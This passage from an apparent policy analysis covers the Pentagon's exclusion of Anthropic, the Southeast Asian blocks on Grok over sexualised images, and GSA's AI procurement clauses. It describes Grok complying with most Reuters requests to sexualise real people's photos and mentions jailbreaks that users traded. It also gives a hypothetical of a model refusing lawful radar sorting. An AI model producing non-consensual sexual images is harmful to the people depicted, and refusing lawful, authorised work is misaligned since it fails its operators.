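Lin struck down the posts and the Section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under Section 4713. Their readings of the two statutes are compatible, because a company could be "any person" who might "manipulate" a product under Section 4713 without being "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system under Section 3252.

The findings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile. Lin was judging Hegseth's and Trump's posts as well as a formal designation, and the posts contained the angriest language and the broadest ban. Hegseth may have excluded Anthropic over the contract and denounced it over the publicity. But Lin found that the formal designation was retaliatory too, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld, so the courts disagree about his motive for excluding Anthropic.

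The D.C. Circuit can't overrule Lin, because appeals from her decisions go to the Ninth Circuit. The government appealed her March injunction there, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies remain free to use it. This split has confused some advice to contractors. A law firm's account of the August ruling, published on Mondaq, told them that the designation was no longer in effect. That was true only of the Section 3252 designation, so a contractor that resumed using Claude on a Pentagon project could have broken its contract.

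Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the odds are better than usual here because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

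### The Pentagon's best case

A military needs to know that its equipment will work whenever it gives a lawful order. Suppose a missile defence system at a base uses Claude to sort incoming objects on radar, and missiles arrive faster than officers can approve each shot, so the commander lawfully switches the system to automatic. A model trained to avoid autonomous killing might then stop sorting, and people on the base could die because of a training decision its developer made with a different situation in mind.

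A procedure for exceptions might not help. Michael says Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request one. The Pentagon would not have time to do that during a missile attack. It is also reasonable to want elected officials, who answer to voters and courts, to decide how the country fights.

Limits trained into a model can also be clumsier than limits in a contract. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose job is to study dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing suggests bad faith, but a soldier may not have time to wait for a fix.

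This is a strong argument for buying a different model, which the Pentagon was always free to do, but a weaker one for designating Anthropic a security risk. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

The government's best reply is that ending Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from products that other companies sell to the Pentagon. The rules on DeepSeek show that this is a real difficulty. But Michael did not mention it in his memo, and the Pentagon could use ordinary contract terms to ask contractors to disclose and replace Claude. Lin noted that normal procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors, and that the record contained no explanation of why such measures would be inadequate.

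The Pentagon's behaviour also suggests that officials were not very afraid of the model. They planned to keep using Claude for up to six months during a war, which is defensible because removing it overnight might have been more dangerous. Michael's email about being "very close" to a new contract is harder to explain, as he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" two days earlier. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

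### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic mainly argues that declining a contract term is not sabotage. Sabotage depends on the victim not knowing about it, but Anthropic put its limits in writing, explained them for months and left the Pentagon free to use another supplier. Similarly, an army that knows its trucks can't cross deep water can plan another route, so the manufacturer hasn't subverted it by selling trucks with that limit.

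Every software company arranges and controls how its product works, so under the majority's reading of "manipulate," almost any of them could qualify as a supply chain risk if the secretary disliked the result. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the government could treat a cloud provider as such a risk for warning that it will cut off service over unpaid bills.

The text does give the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in Section 4713 where it had written "an adversary" in Section 3252, and it applied "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But the others are things a supplier would do against its customer's interests, usually in secret. Henderson's narrower reading fits that list better, and it still lets the Pentagon reject a product simply because it doesn't do what the Pentagon wants.

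Anthropic's argument is less convincing about the practical danger. A disclosed limit can still cause a failure, especially if the model applies it too broadly. The danger therefore depends largely on whether the two limits were only in the contract or also in the model.

Judge Lin recorded as undisputed that the limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it could not see how the military used Claude. Judge Katsas, by contrast, wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

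Both could be right, because Anthropic trains each model before delivery but can't change it afterwards. In that case, the best protection is the testing the Pentagon already does. If a new version refuses to sort radar tracks in automatic mode, the testers can reject it and keep the old one. They might miss a rare failure, but that could happen with any developer's models, including those of companies that accepted all lawful uses.

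### A penalty for keeping a limit

The Pentagon used the threat of exclusion to press Anthropic to loosen safety limits, whereas an outsider penalty is meant to make developers accept them. Anthropic judged that a model was not safe enough for a particular purpose, which is the kind of judgement that pledges like the Seoul commitments call for. It was not defending the Seoul pledge itself, since those commitments don't forbid either of the disputed uses.

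The threat did not make Anthropic drop either limit, even though the company said the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It had given up most of its other restrictions earlier, during ordinary negotiations. A developer that cares enough about a limit may therefore keep it even when a very large customer objects.

The Pentagon could nonetheless get what it wanted from a rival. OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with AI within hours of the break with Anthropic. A developer thinking of promising similar limits would see that it could lose a contract to a competitor by doing so. This would worry it less if its main competitors had made the same promise, because the Pentagon would have fewer alternative suppliers.

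Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. After the September ruling, Michael wrote on X that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

It is unclear what Anthropic could do to end the exclusion. The Section 3252 letter called the exclusion permanent and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal. Michael's emails suggest that the right contract wording might have been enough in March. But the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral views into a future model whatever the contract said. If the Pentagon believed that, signing would not have removed the risk, so Anthropic had less reason to concede.

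The D.C. Circuit's reading could also affect safety measures unrelated to surveillance or weapons. For example, a developer's published framework might require its models to refuse detailed questions about nerve agents that a military laboratory needs answered to test gas masks. The sensible solution would be a special version for the laboratory, as Anthropic made Claude Gov for national security users. But under the majority's reading, the refusal could count as manipulation. If the secretary also found that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would work, he could exclude the developer for following its own safety framework.

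## Grok: blocked over harmful images, then readmitted

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexual images. The governments objected to the chatbot's output, which xAI could change, not to the company's nationality. All three began restoring access within about three weeks, after xAI or Musk's social network X promised better safeguards.

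### From launch to backlash

Grok's image generation and editing tools reached all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Because Grok is built into X, a user could ask it to alter a stranger's photograph and the result would appear in public. At the peak in early January, users had Grok undress people in photographs thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

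On 8 January xAI limited the image tools to paying subscribers while it worked on the safeguards, as The Jakarta Post's *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) reported. The restriction reduced the number of people who could make the images but didn't stop Grok from generating them, and Virginia's lawyers later wrote that it "simply made that generation profitable".

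### Three national blocks in a week

Indonesia acted first, on 10 January. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation on private online services. Article 9 requires providers to ensure their systems do not contain or spread prohibited content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency, reported that the ministry also summoned X to explain the harm and propose concrete technical measures against it.

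Malaysia's communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), first warned X and xAI in notices sent on 3 and 8 January. It considered X's response inadequate and ordered internet providers to block Grok from 11 January, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). Italy's privacy regulator had not ordered internet providers to block DeepSeek.

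Users in Malaysia and Indonesia reported that Grok's own website was blocked but the version inside X still worked, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*. If they were right, the blocks left Grok available on X, where the images were doing the most harm.

The Philippines followed with its own ban on Grok on 16 January, two days after X announced worldwide curbs on the images. Henry Aguda, the secretary for information and communications technology, described the ban as a proactive measure.

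| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Access restored | From 1 February, on conditions | 23 January | 21 January |
| Laws that officials cited | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, Online Safety Act 2025 | Anti-Child Pornography Act 2009, Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 |
| Main basis for readmission | A written commitment from X | X's confirmation that it had put safeguards in place | Information from xAI and a technical assessment by several agencies |

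From the start, officials presented the blocks as "conditional and corrective", in the words of RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. MCMC said its restriction would last until X had effective safeguards, particularly for images of women and children, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. Aguda offered xAI a reward for protecting Filipinos, saying "you can use us as a reference in other countries", as reported in Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*. None of the device bans against DeepSeek came with a comparable offer.

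### What X and xAI promised

On 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). This was X's main promise, and it applied worldwide, including to paying users. X also promised further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, without naming those places.

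X's commitments to individual governments are vaguer. According to MARKETECH APAC (2026), X gave Indonesia a written commitment covering stronger technical protections, limits on certain features, better enforcement of its own policies and procedures for responding to incidents. Almost any company could claim to have done all four. A firmer commitment would have specified which requests Grok must refuse and how often it could fail.

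Philippine officials gave two versions of what xAI had agreed to. The country's cybercrime centre said Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). This suggests xAI would remove the editing tools. But when Aguda's department lifted the ban, it described tighter limits on prompts about real people and stricter enforcement of xAI's rules, which would leave the tools in place.

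Malaysia's regulator did not specify which measures X had taken, The Sun Malaysia reported.

### What the regulators checked

The Philippines made the strongest claim to have checked Grok's safeguards. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," said Renato Paraiso of the cybercrime centre, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). But the same article reports that the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) relied on information from xAI when it judged the immediate problem solved. It is unclear whether anyone in the government tested Grok by asking it to undress a person in a photograph.

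Malaysia relied even more on the company. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, met X's representatives on 21 January, and they told him the safeguards were in place. The next day he told parliament that people could no longer use Grok to make sexually explicit or obscene images. MCMC restored access a day later, citing X's explanations and "initial confirmation", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

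Indonesia was more open about how little it had established. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called X's written commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). All three governments said they would keep monitoring Grok, but none appears to have published the results.

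### Whether the promises held

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January, though with so few requests, some of that fall could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time, so the problem was avoidable.

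By the second round, Malaysia and the Philippines had already readmitted Grok.

The test results gave regulators good reason to test Grok themselves, but they don't prove that X broke its word to either country. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, and users in Southeast Asia may have had a stricter version. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so Fahmi's statement about explicit images could still have been true.

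X kept at least part of its promise. The reporters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale. They got theirs from the chatbot itself, where the result can stay private. This is an improvement for a woman whose altered picture would otherwise have appeared under her own post, but it doesn't help her if a colleague makes one privately and passes it round the office.

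The dispute over the January promises has continued. In July a British lawmaker suing xAI asked a court to stop Grok from being able to make such images of her, according to Reuters' *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI seeks order to stop Grok* (2026). On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that X's January statements were misleading because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. It also alleges that the companies were slow to deal with jailbreaks that users openly traded.

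No court appears to have ruled on these claims. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). None of the three Southeast Asian governments appears to have blocked Grok again. MCMC also said on 13 January that it would take X and xAI to court, but the outcome is unclear.

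### Grok on the federal price list

The US government was a Grok customer throughout. xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, at the same time as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in September it agreed to sell Grok to federal agencies through the General Services Administration (GSA), according to TechCrunch's *Coalition demands federal Grok ban over nonconsensual sexual content*.

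Before the GSA deal, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the White House budget office to suspend Grok. Its first letter, on 28 August 2025, raised concerns about safety, accuracy and political neutrality. In a second letter that October, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), the coalition complained that the GSA had since made Grok available to every agency. It sent a third, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), to the budget office's director, Russell Vought, on 2 February, the day after Indonesia began readmitting Grok. The coalition now cited the sexual images and argued that they came from "system-level failures".

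On 9 January, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the images, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). A month later, another group of senators called a federal agency's potential use of Grok "troubling", according to Senator Schiff's office (2026).

Neither the budget office nor the GSA appears to have suspended Grok in response. On 15 March, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about reports that he had let xAI into classified systems despite concerns at the National Security Agency and the GSA. If those reports are right, the GSA had doubts about a product it was offering to the whole government.

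Hegseth had signed the designations against Anthropic twelve days before Warren's letter. A developer watching both cases could conclude that the Pentagon was more troubled by Anthropic's model refusing two military uses than by Grok refusing too few requests.

### Why the same conduct led to opposite decisions

The governments had partly different responsibilities. Indonesia's ministry and Malaysia's MCMC protect the public from harmful content, and Grok was producing it on a huge scale. A purchasing official has to judge whether a product is safe and useful for the agency. An agency that wants Grok to summarise public comments is unlikely to use it to generate images of people undressed, and cancelling the subscription would not protect the people whose photographs are on X.

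The coalition's best answer is that the images are evidence of the developer's carelessness. xAI launched a tool without safeguards that its competitors had, and it may have been equally careless about matters important to a federal agency, such as whether the model resists hijacking. That suspicion is reasonable, but it is a better reason to test the version the agency is buying than to assume that version is unsafe.

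Purchasing officials could also have protected the public by suspending Grok until xAI showed that it refused requests for harmful images. This would have penalized xAI for its conduct and given it a clear way to end the suspension. But officials would have had to consider xAI's treatment of the public part of their job, and the rules behind the DeepSeek and Anthropic exclusions deal with dangers to the government's own systems.

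### How much the case shows about conditional exclusion

Grok is the clearest example so far of governments shutting out an AI developer over its model's behaviour and readmitting it after it promised changes. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek also ended with concessions, but they concerned personal data. The Southeast Asian blocks show that a government can do this quickly under ordinary laws on online content.

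It is much less clear that the blocks caused the change. They may well have helped, since X had failed to satisfy MCMC's earlier notices but announced its worldwide curbs four days after Indonesia's block and three days after Malaysia's. But European regulators and American senators were pressing the company in the same week, and X might have made the same announcement without the blocks. The Philippines' ban came after the announcement, so it could not have contributed.

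Short blocks also give a company little reason to test its product before launch if it can release the product without safeguards, gain users for a few weeks and return after a meeting and a letter. A government could fix this by restoring access only after the model passed a test like the Reuters one. It could write 50 requests of its own, run them from inside the country and repeat the test each month, which would take a handful of officials a few days.

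Such a test is simple to run because the harm is easy to see. Anyone can tell whether Grok has put a stranger in a bikini, and Malaysia had 17 reports and complaints to cite. Safety pledges mostly concern dangers that may not have appeared yet. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, officials would need specialists to find out, and there might be no complaints until it was too late. To enforce a pledge, a minister would have to block a popular chatbot because its developer had skipped some tests, even though users saw nothing wrong with it. The Grok case offers little evidence that governments would do that.

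xAI could also repair Grok after the blocks because it ran the image tools on its own servers, so one update could reach every user. Had it published the weights of an image model as willing as Grok, people who had downloaded them could have gone on making the pictures whatever xAI promised Jakarta.

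## Purchasing rules that favour vetted vendors

A vetted-vendor rule can exclude a developer without naming it, unlike the measures against DeepSeek, Anthropic and Grok, which each named a company or its product. If an agency buys chatbots only from companies whose servers have passed a federal security review, it won't buy DeepSeek's hosted service, and no official has to accuse DeepSeek of anything. The developer also knows from the start that it can meet the condition and bid again.

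Vendors can't meet every purchasing condition by changing their practices. A Chinese developer can encrypt its servers to meet a security requirement, for example, but it can't easily change its nationality. The behaviour a vetted-vendor rule encourages therefore depends on what officials vet for, and American federal officials have so far vetted mainly for data security, nationality and political neutrality.

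### The budget office's memoranda

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22 on how federal agencies should buy AI. According to an analysis on Mondaq (2026), the memorandum made it national policy to buy American and to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. It also restricted vendors' use of government data to train their models.

Political neutrality came next. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to stop agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", as Mondaq (2026) quotes it. The budget office put the order into practice that December with a second memorandum, M-26-04. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists what agencies must request from vendors of large language models:

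- a policy that distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses of the model
- model, system or data cards, which summarise the training, the risks found, the steps taken against them and the model's benchmark scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to send feedback

The cards are the closest thing on this list to a safety condition. A developer that had found its model could help someone write malware would presumably have to list that as a risk. But it would only have to describe the risk, and an agency could still buy the model.

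According to a Mondaq critique of GSA's draft clause (2026), the budget office called compliance with the memorandum "material to contract eligibility and payment". That wording could expose a vendor to the False Claims Act, under which a company that wrongly bills the government may owe triple damages, and an employee who knows about the problem can bring the case. Companies that break the Seoul commitments face no comparable liability.

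### FedRAMP and the discount agreements

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services that agencies use. Its reviewers check how a service protects data, such as who can log in and whether the data is encrypted, but they don't test whether an AI model would explain how to make a nerve agent.

FedRAMP would not necessarily keep out a Chinese model. An American cloud company could run DeepSeek's weights on servers that FedRAMP has already authorized, and the data would stay where the reviewers expected it. The Homeland Security order, not FedRAMP, stops civilian agencies from using such a service.

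In August 2025 GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that federal, state and local governments can buy from. OpenAI and Anthropic were still waiting for FedRAMP approval, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. They worked around this by offering their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

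The companies also cut their prices. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1 that month, Google followed at 47 cents, and xAI at 42 cents in September. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing service, said it was looking for "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias", but didn't mention dangerous capabilities.

A vendor that passed the usual checks could still lose its place on the schedule for another reason. GSA removed Anthropic in early 2026 after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

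### The March draft

On 6 March 2026, three days after Defense Secretary Hegseth signed the designations against Anthropic, GSA published a draft contract clause for AI, numbered 552.239-7001. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms of service. Companies on the schedule would have had 60 days to accept it or lose their access.

Three provisions of GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) drew most of the attention. Contractors could use only "American AI Systems", with no components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. The government would receive a licence to use each system "for any lawful Government purpose". And the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

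The draft's nationality rule was so strict that a single foreign software library could have disqualified an otherwise American product. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, objected that even US-based firms use foreign cloud infrastructure, employ developers abroad and rely on open-source code written all over the world.

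The ban on refusals would have given civilian agencies much of what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. Vendors would have had to remove restrictions from their terms of use, filters and *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. But GSA wrote that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they could have kept any refusals trained into it.

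The Mondaq critique points out that refusals often exist because a developer has found a subject on which its model is unreliable. Suppose a veterans' benefits chatbot gets too many questions about drug doses wrong, so the company sets it to decline them. The ban on refusals might have made the company remove that instruction, even though another part of the draft required truthful answers.

### The June draft

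GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and published a rewritten clause on 17 June. The new version covers only large language models that process government data.

The ban on foreign components became a preference. Contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models developed, managed and operated by US-incorporated companies and protected from foreign control. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that incidental foreign parts, such as open-source code or published research, would be acceptable if they created no security risk or foreign control. The core model could not come from a company influenced by an adversary government.

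A small firm might sell the Department of Veterans Affairs a tool for searching old disability claims, built on a model from the French developer Mistral. The March draft would have forced the firm to replace the model. Under the June draft, the firm might have kept it by showing that no American model did the job as well. It is unclear how hard the firm would have to look for an American model, because "maximize" sets no measurable standard.

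GSA also dropped the licence to use a model for any lawful purpose. The government could instead use a model only for the work described in the contract, and only through features the company already sold commercially.

Law firms disagree about whether GSA kept the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues, of Holland & Knight, list it among the provisions that stayed largely unchanged. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, write that GSA removed it along with the broad licence. Even if Letson and colleagues are right, the narrower licence would have weakened the ban, since a vendor could argue that its usual safeguards were part of the commercial product the government had bought.

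The June draft was stricter on political neutrality than the March draft. In March, GSA had asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow its unbiased AI principles, but the June draft required them to ensure that the model complied. However, GSA removed the earlier draft's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

The revision only partly satisfied some critics. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the more flexible approach to foreign ownership. But it said developers of open-weight models could not meet the duties contractors would have to pass down to them. This is a real difficulty, since such developers often don't know who uses their models. BSA, a software industry association, asked GSA to remove the foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components, and the software company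 Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

### The clause of 28 September

GSA issued its final text on 28 September and made it mandatory for new solicitations from 19 October. It used a *class deviation*, which lets it depart from its own regulations without completing a formal rulemaking. The clause will stay in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA could therefore add or drop a condition fairly quickly.

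According to a comparison on Mondaq (2026), the clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's own back-office use, so a consultancy that uses ChatGPT to plan its staff rota has nothing to report.

Contractors must still maximise the use of models developed, managed and operated in the United States and protected from foreign control, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with foreign requirements. A developer that had strengthened its safeguards to comply with the European Union's AI Act would probably have to disclose this. Disclosure isn't a penalty in itself, but the rule puts that safety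 improvement in the same category as interference by the Chinese government.

GSA has removed most of the wording about unbiased AI. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah", according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. She added that GSA had limited freedom here because the president's order on neutrality still binds agencies.

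However, GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject a vendor whose content they disliked. That is a reasonable fear, especially since GSA's earlier drafts let it keep its benchmarks largely secret, which would make it hard for developers to prepare for the tests.

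The table shows how the most disputed provisions changed.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for US models, incidental foreign parts allowed | Preference kept, with exceptions for some open models | Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement opposed the ban, and BSA opposed the limits that remained in June |
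| Use for any lawful purpose | Included | Dropped | No reported return | PSC welcomed the narrower licence |
| No refusals based on vendor policy | Included | Law firms disagree | Not mentioned by FedScoop, MeriTalk or Legal 500 | Lawyers warned that it would override vendors' safeguards |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Duty to ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy, with government tests for ideological content | EFF and other civil society groups objected to the principles |
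| Duties on the supply chain | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four kinds of provider | Duties only for subcontractors that handle government data | PSC and Nvidia objected to duties on model developers |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time | The Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the firmer power |

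Later accounts don't mention refusals, which suggests that the ban is gone but doesn't prove it. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), for example, concentrates on data, suppliers and deadlines, so it might have left out the ban for lack of space.

Industry pressure led GSA to drop its ban on foreign components and most of its neutrality principles within seven months of first publishing them, though it kept a narrower version of its core rules on government data. Companies would probably oppose a demanding safety condition as well. They might oppose it less if they had already promised to meet its terms, since the condition would then require little more of them and would also bind their competitors.

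### Which open models get an exception

Contractors don't have to pass GSA's rules on foreign control down to a *fully open* model, one whose developer has released the architecture, weights, code and training data. This exception doesn't cover a model whose developer has released only the weights.

The Swiss model Apertus would probably qualify as fully open under GSA's test, because the universities behind it published its training data as well as its weights. DeepSeek's R1 would not, and Alibaba's Qwen models probably wouldn't either. The test is easier to apply than the South Australian and Victorian condition about the codebase, because it lists what the developer has to release.

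Publishing the training data lets outsiders look for some hidden problems, so the exception makes sense for security. It is not much use as a safety test, because a fully open model could still help someone attack a power station.

### The White House Accord

The day after GSA issued the clause, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

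None of the conditions that lawyers and reporters describe in GSA's clause depends on signing the accord, and a company that stayed out can sell to agencies on the same terms as one that joined. An official might still use discretion to prefer a signatory when two bids are otherwise equal.

Anthropic's case suggests that signing the accord carries little weight with purchasing officials. The company signed in September, but the administration was still defending the company's exclusion from Pentagon work in November. If signing did not help a developer the government had already excluded, other companies have little reason to expect a reward for it.

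### California's attestations

California has moved closer to vetting developers' safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom's 2026 executive order on AI purchasing directs state agencies to recommend certifications in which vendors would attest to and explain their policies. These policies appear to cover harmful bias, civil rights violations, and illegal content such as sexual images of children.

This kind of certification would require xAI to explain, before selling Grok to the state, how it stops people from using it to undress strangers in photographs. No federal purchasing rule seems to have required this. But the state would start from the company's own account, and X's assurances in January 2026 show how far such an account can differ from what reporters find when they try the product. The certification also wouldn't cover most of the dangers in the Seoul commitments, such as help with biological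 weapons.

The order also appears to let California judge federal supply chain designations for itself. The state's chief information security officer would review a designation, and state departments could keep buying from the company if the officer considered the designation improper. Anthropic could be barred from Pentagon contracts and still sell Claude to California's tax office. This would protect a developer from an undeserved federal penalty, but it would also weaken a federal outsider penalty, since a large state could decline to follow it.

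### The European Union's proposals

The European Union is also concerned about foreign control, but some of the companies it worries about are American. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict their suppliers in critical sectors such as energy and telecommunications. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

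The Commission went further with its own purchasing in October 2025, when it opened a tender worth up to €180 million for *sovereign cloud* services, meaning those that foreign governments can't easily control or cut off. It assessed bidders against eight objectives, including their exposure to foreign law, the origin of their technology and their environmental sustainability. Bidders had to reach a minimum level on each objective and could earn a better score by exceeding it.

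Scoring vendors is more flexible than banning them. An American cloud company might lose points because American authorities could demand its data, but it could recover some by handing control of its European servers to a local partner. Scoring also gives suppliers a reason to keep improving after they meet the minimum standard.

The same method could work for safety, with points for independent testing or a published safety framework. The Commission's eight objectives include nothing similar, so a European developer with no safety framework could score higher than an American one with an excellent framework.

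### What the conditions vet for

The table sorts the conditions by their main aim, though some have more than one. For example, the rule on foreign control is also meant to protect data, but whether a developer can comply depends largely on its nationality.

| Aim | US federal conditions in force | Conditions dropped, proposed or used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | No training on government data without permission, storage on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services, incident reports within 72 hours, deletion when the contract ends | The EU's tests of exposure to foreign law |
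| Nationality | Preference for US systems, disclosure of changes made for foreign governments | GSA's dropped ban on foreign components, the EU's proposed restrictions on high-risk suppliers |
| Political neutrality | The budget office's unbiased AI principles, GSA's tests for ideological content | GSA's dropped ban on embedding partisan judgments |
| Freedom of use | A licence to use the model for the contracted work | GSA's dropped licence for any lawful purpose, its disputed ban on refusals |
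| Model safety | Cards describing risks and mitigations, notice of weaker guardrails, government tests that may cover safety, means of human oversight | California's planned attestations |

None of these conditions requires a developer to have or follow a safety framework of the kind the Seoul commitments call for. GSA's March draft came fairly close, as it would have let officials request documentation consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But contractors would only have had to hand over existing documents, not set a level of risk at which they would stop.

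GSA's tests could have more effect, because the agency may assess a model for "safety" and can suspend it at any time. An official who found that a model readily helped with cyberattacks could stop using it that day. But the clause doesn't require anyone to run such a test, and it sets no minimum score.

The other safety condition in GSA's clause requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's guardrails. If a developer removed a filter that stops its model from writing malware, the agency would hear about it within about a week and could suspend the model or carry on as before. The condition covers only changes, so a developer that had never built the filter would have nothing to report.

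## What exclusion costs the developer

A purchasing condition or ban can change a developer's behaviour only if losing the business would hurt the developer. Exclusion can hurt it in four ways: the government stops buying, government contractors stop buying, private customers become nervous, and ordinary users lose access or leave. The biggest losses seem to have come from private customers who were legally free to keep buying. The evidence is fairly weak, because much of it comes from the excluded companies, which were trying to persuade a judge.

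### Sales to the government

DeepSeek had very little to lose here, since American and Australian officials mostly used its free app.

Kaspersky was in a similar position in 2017. It said its licences to federal agencies were worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03% of its American sales.

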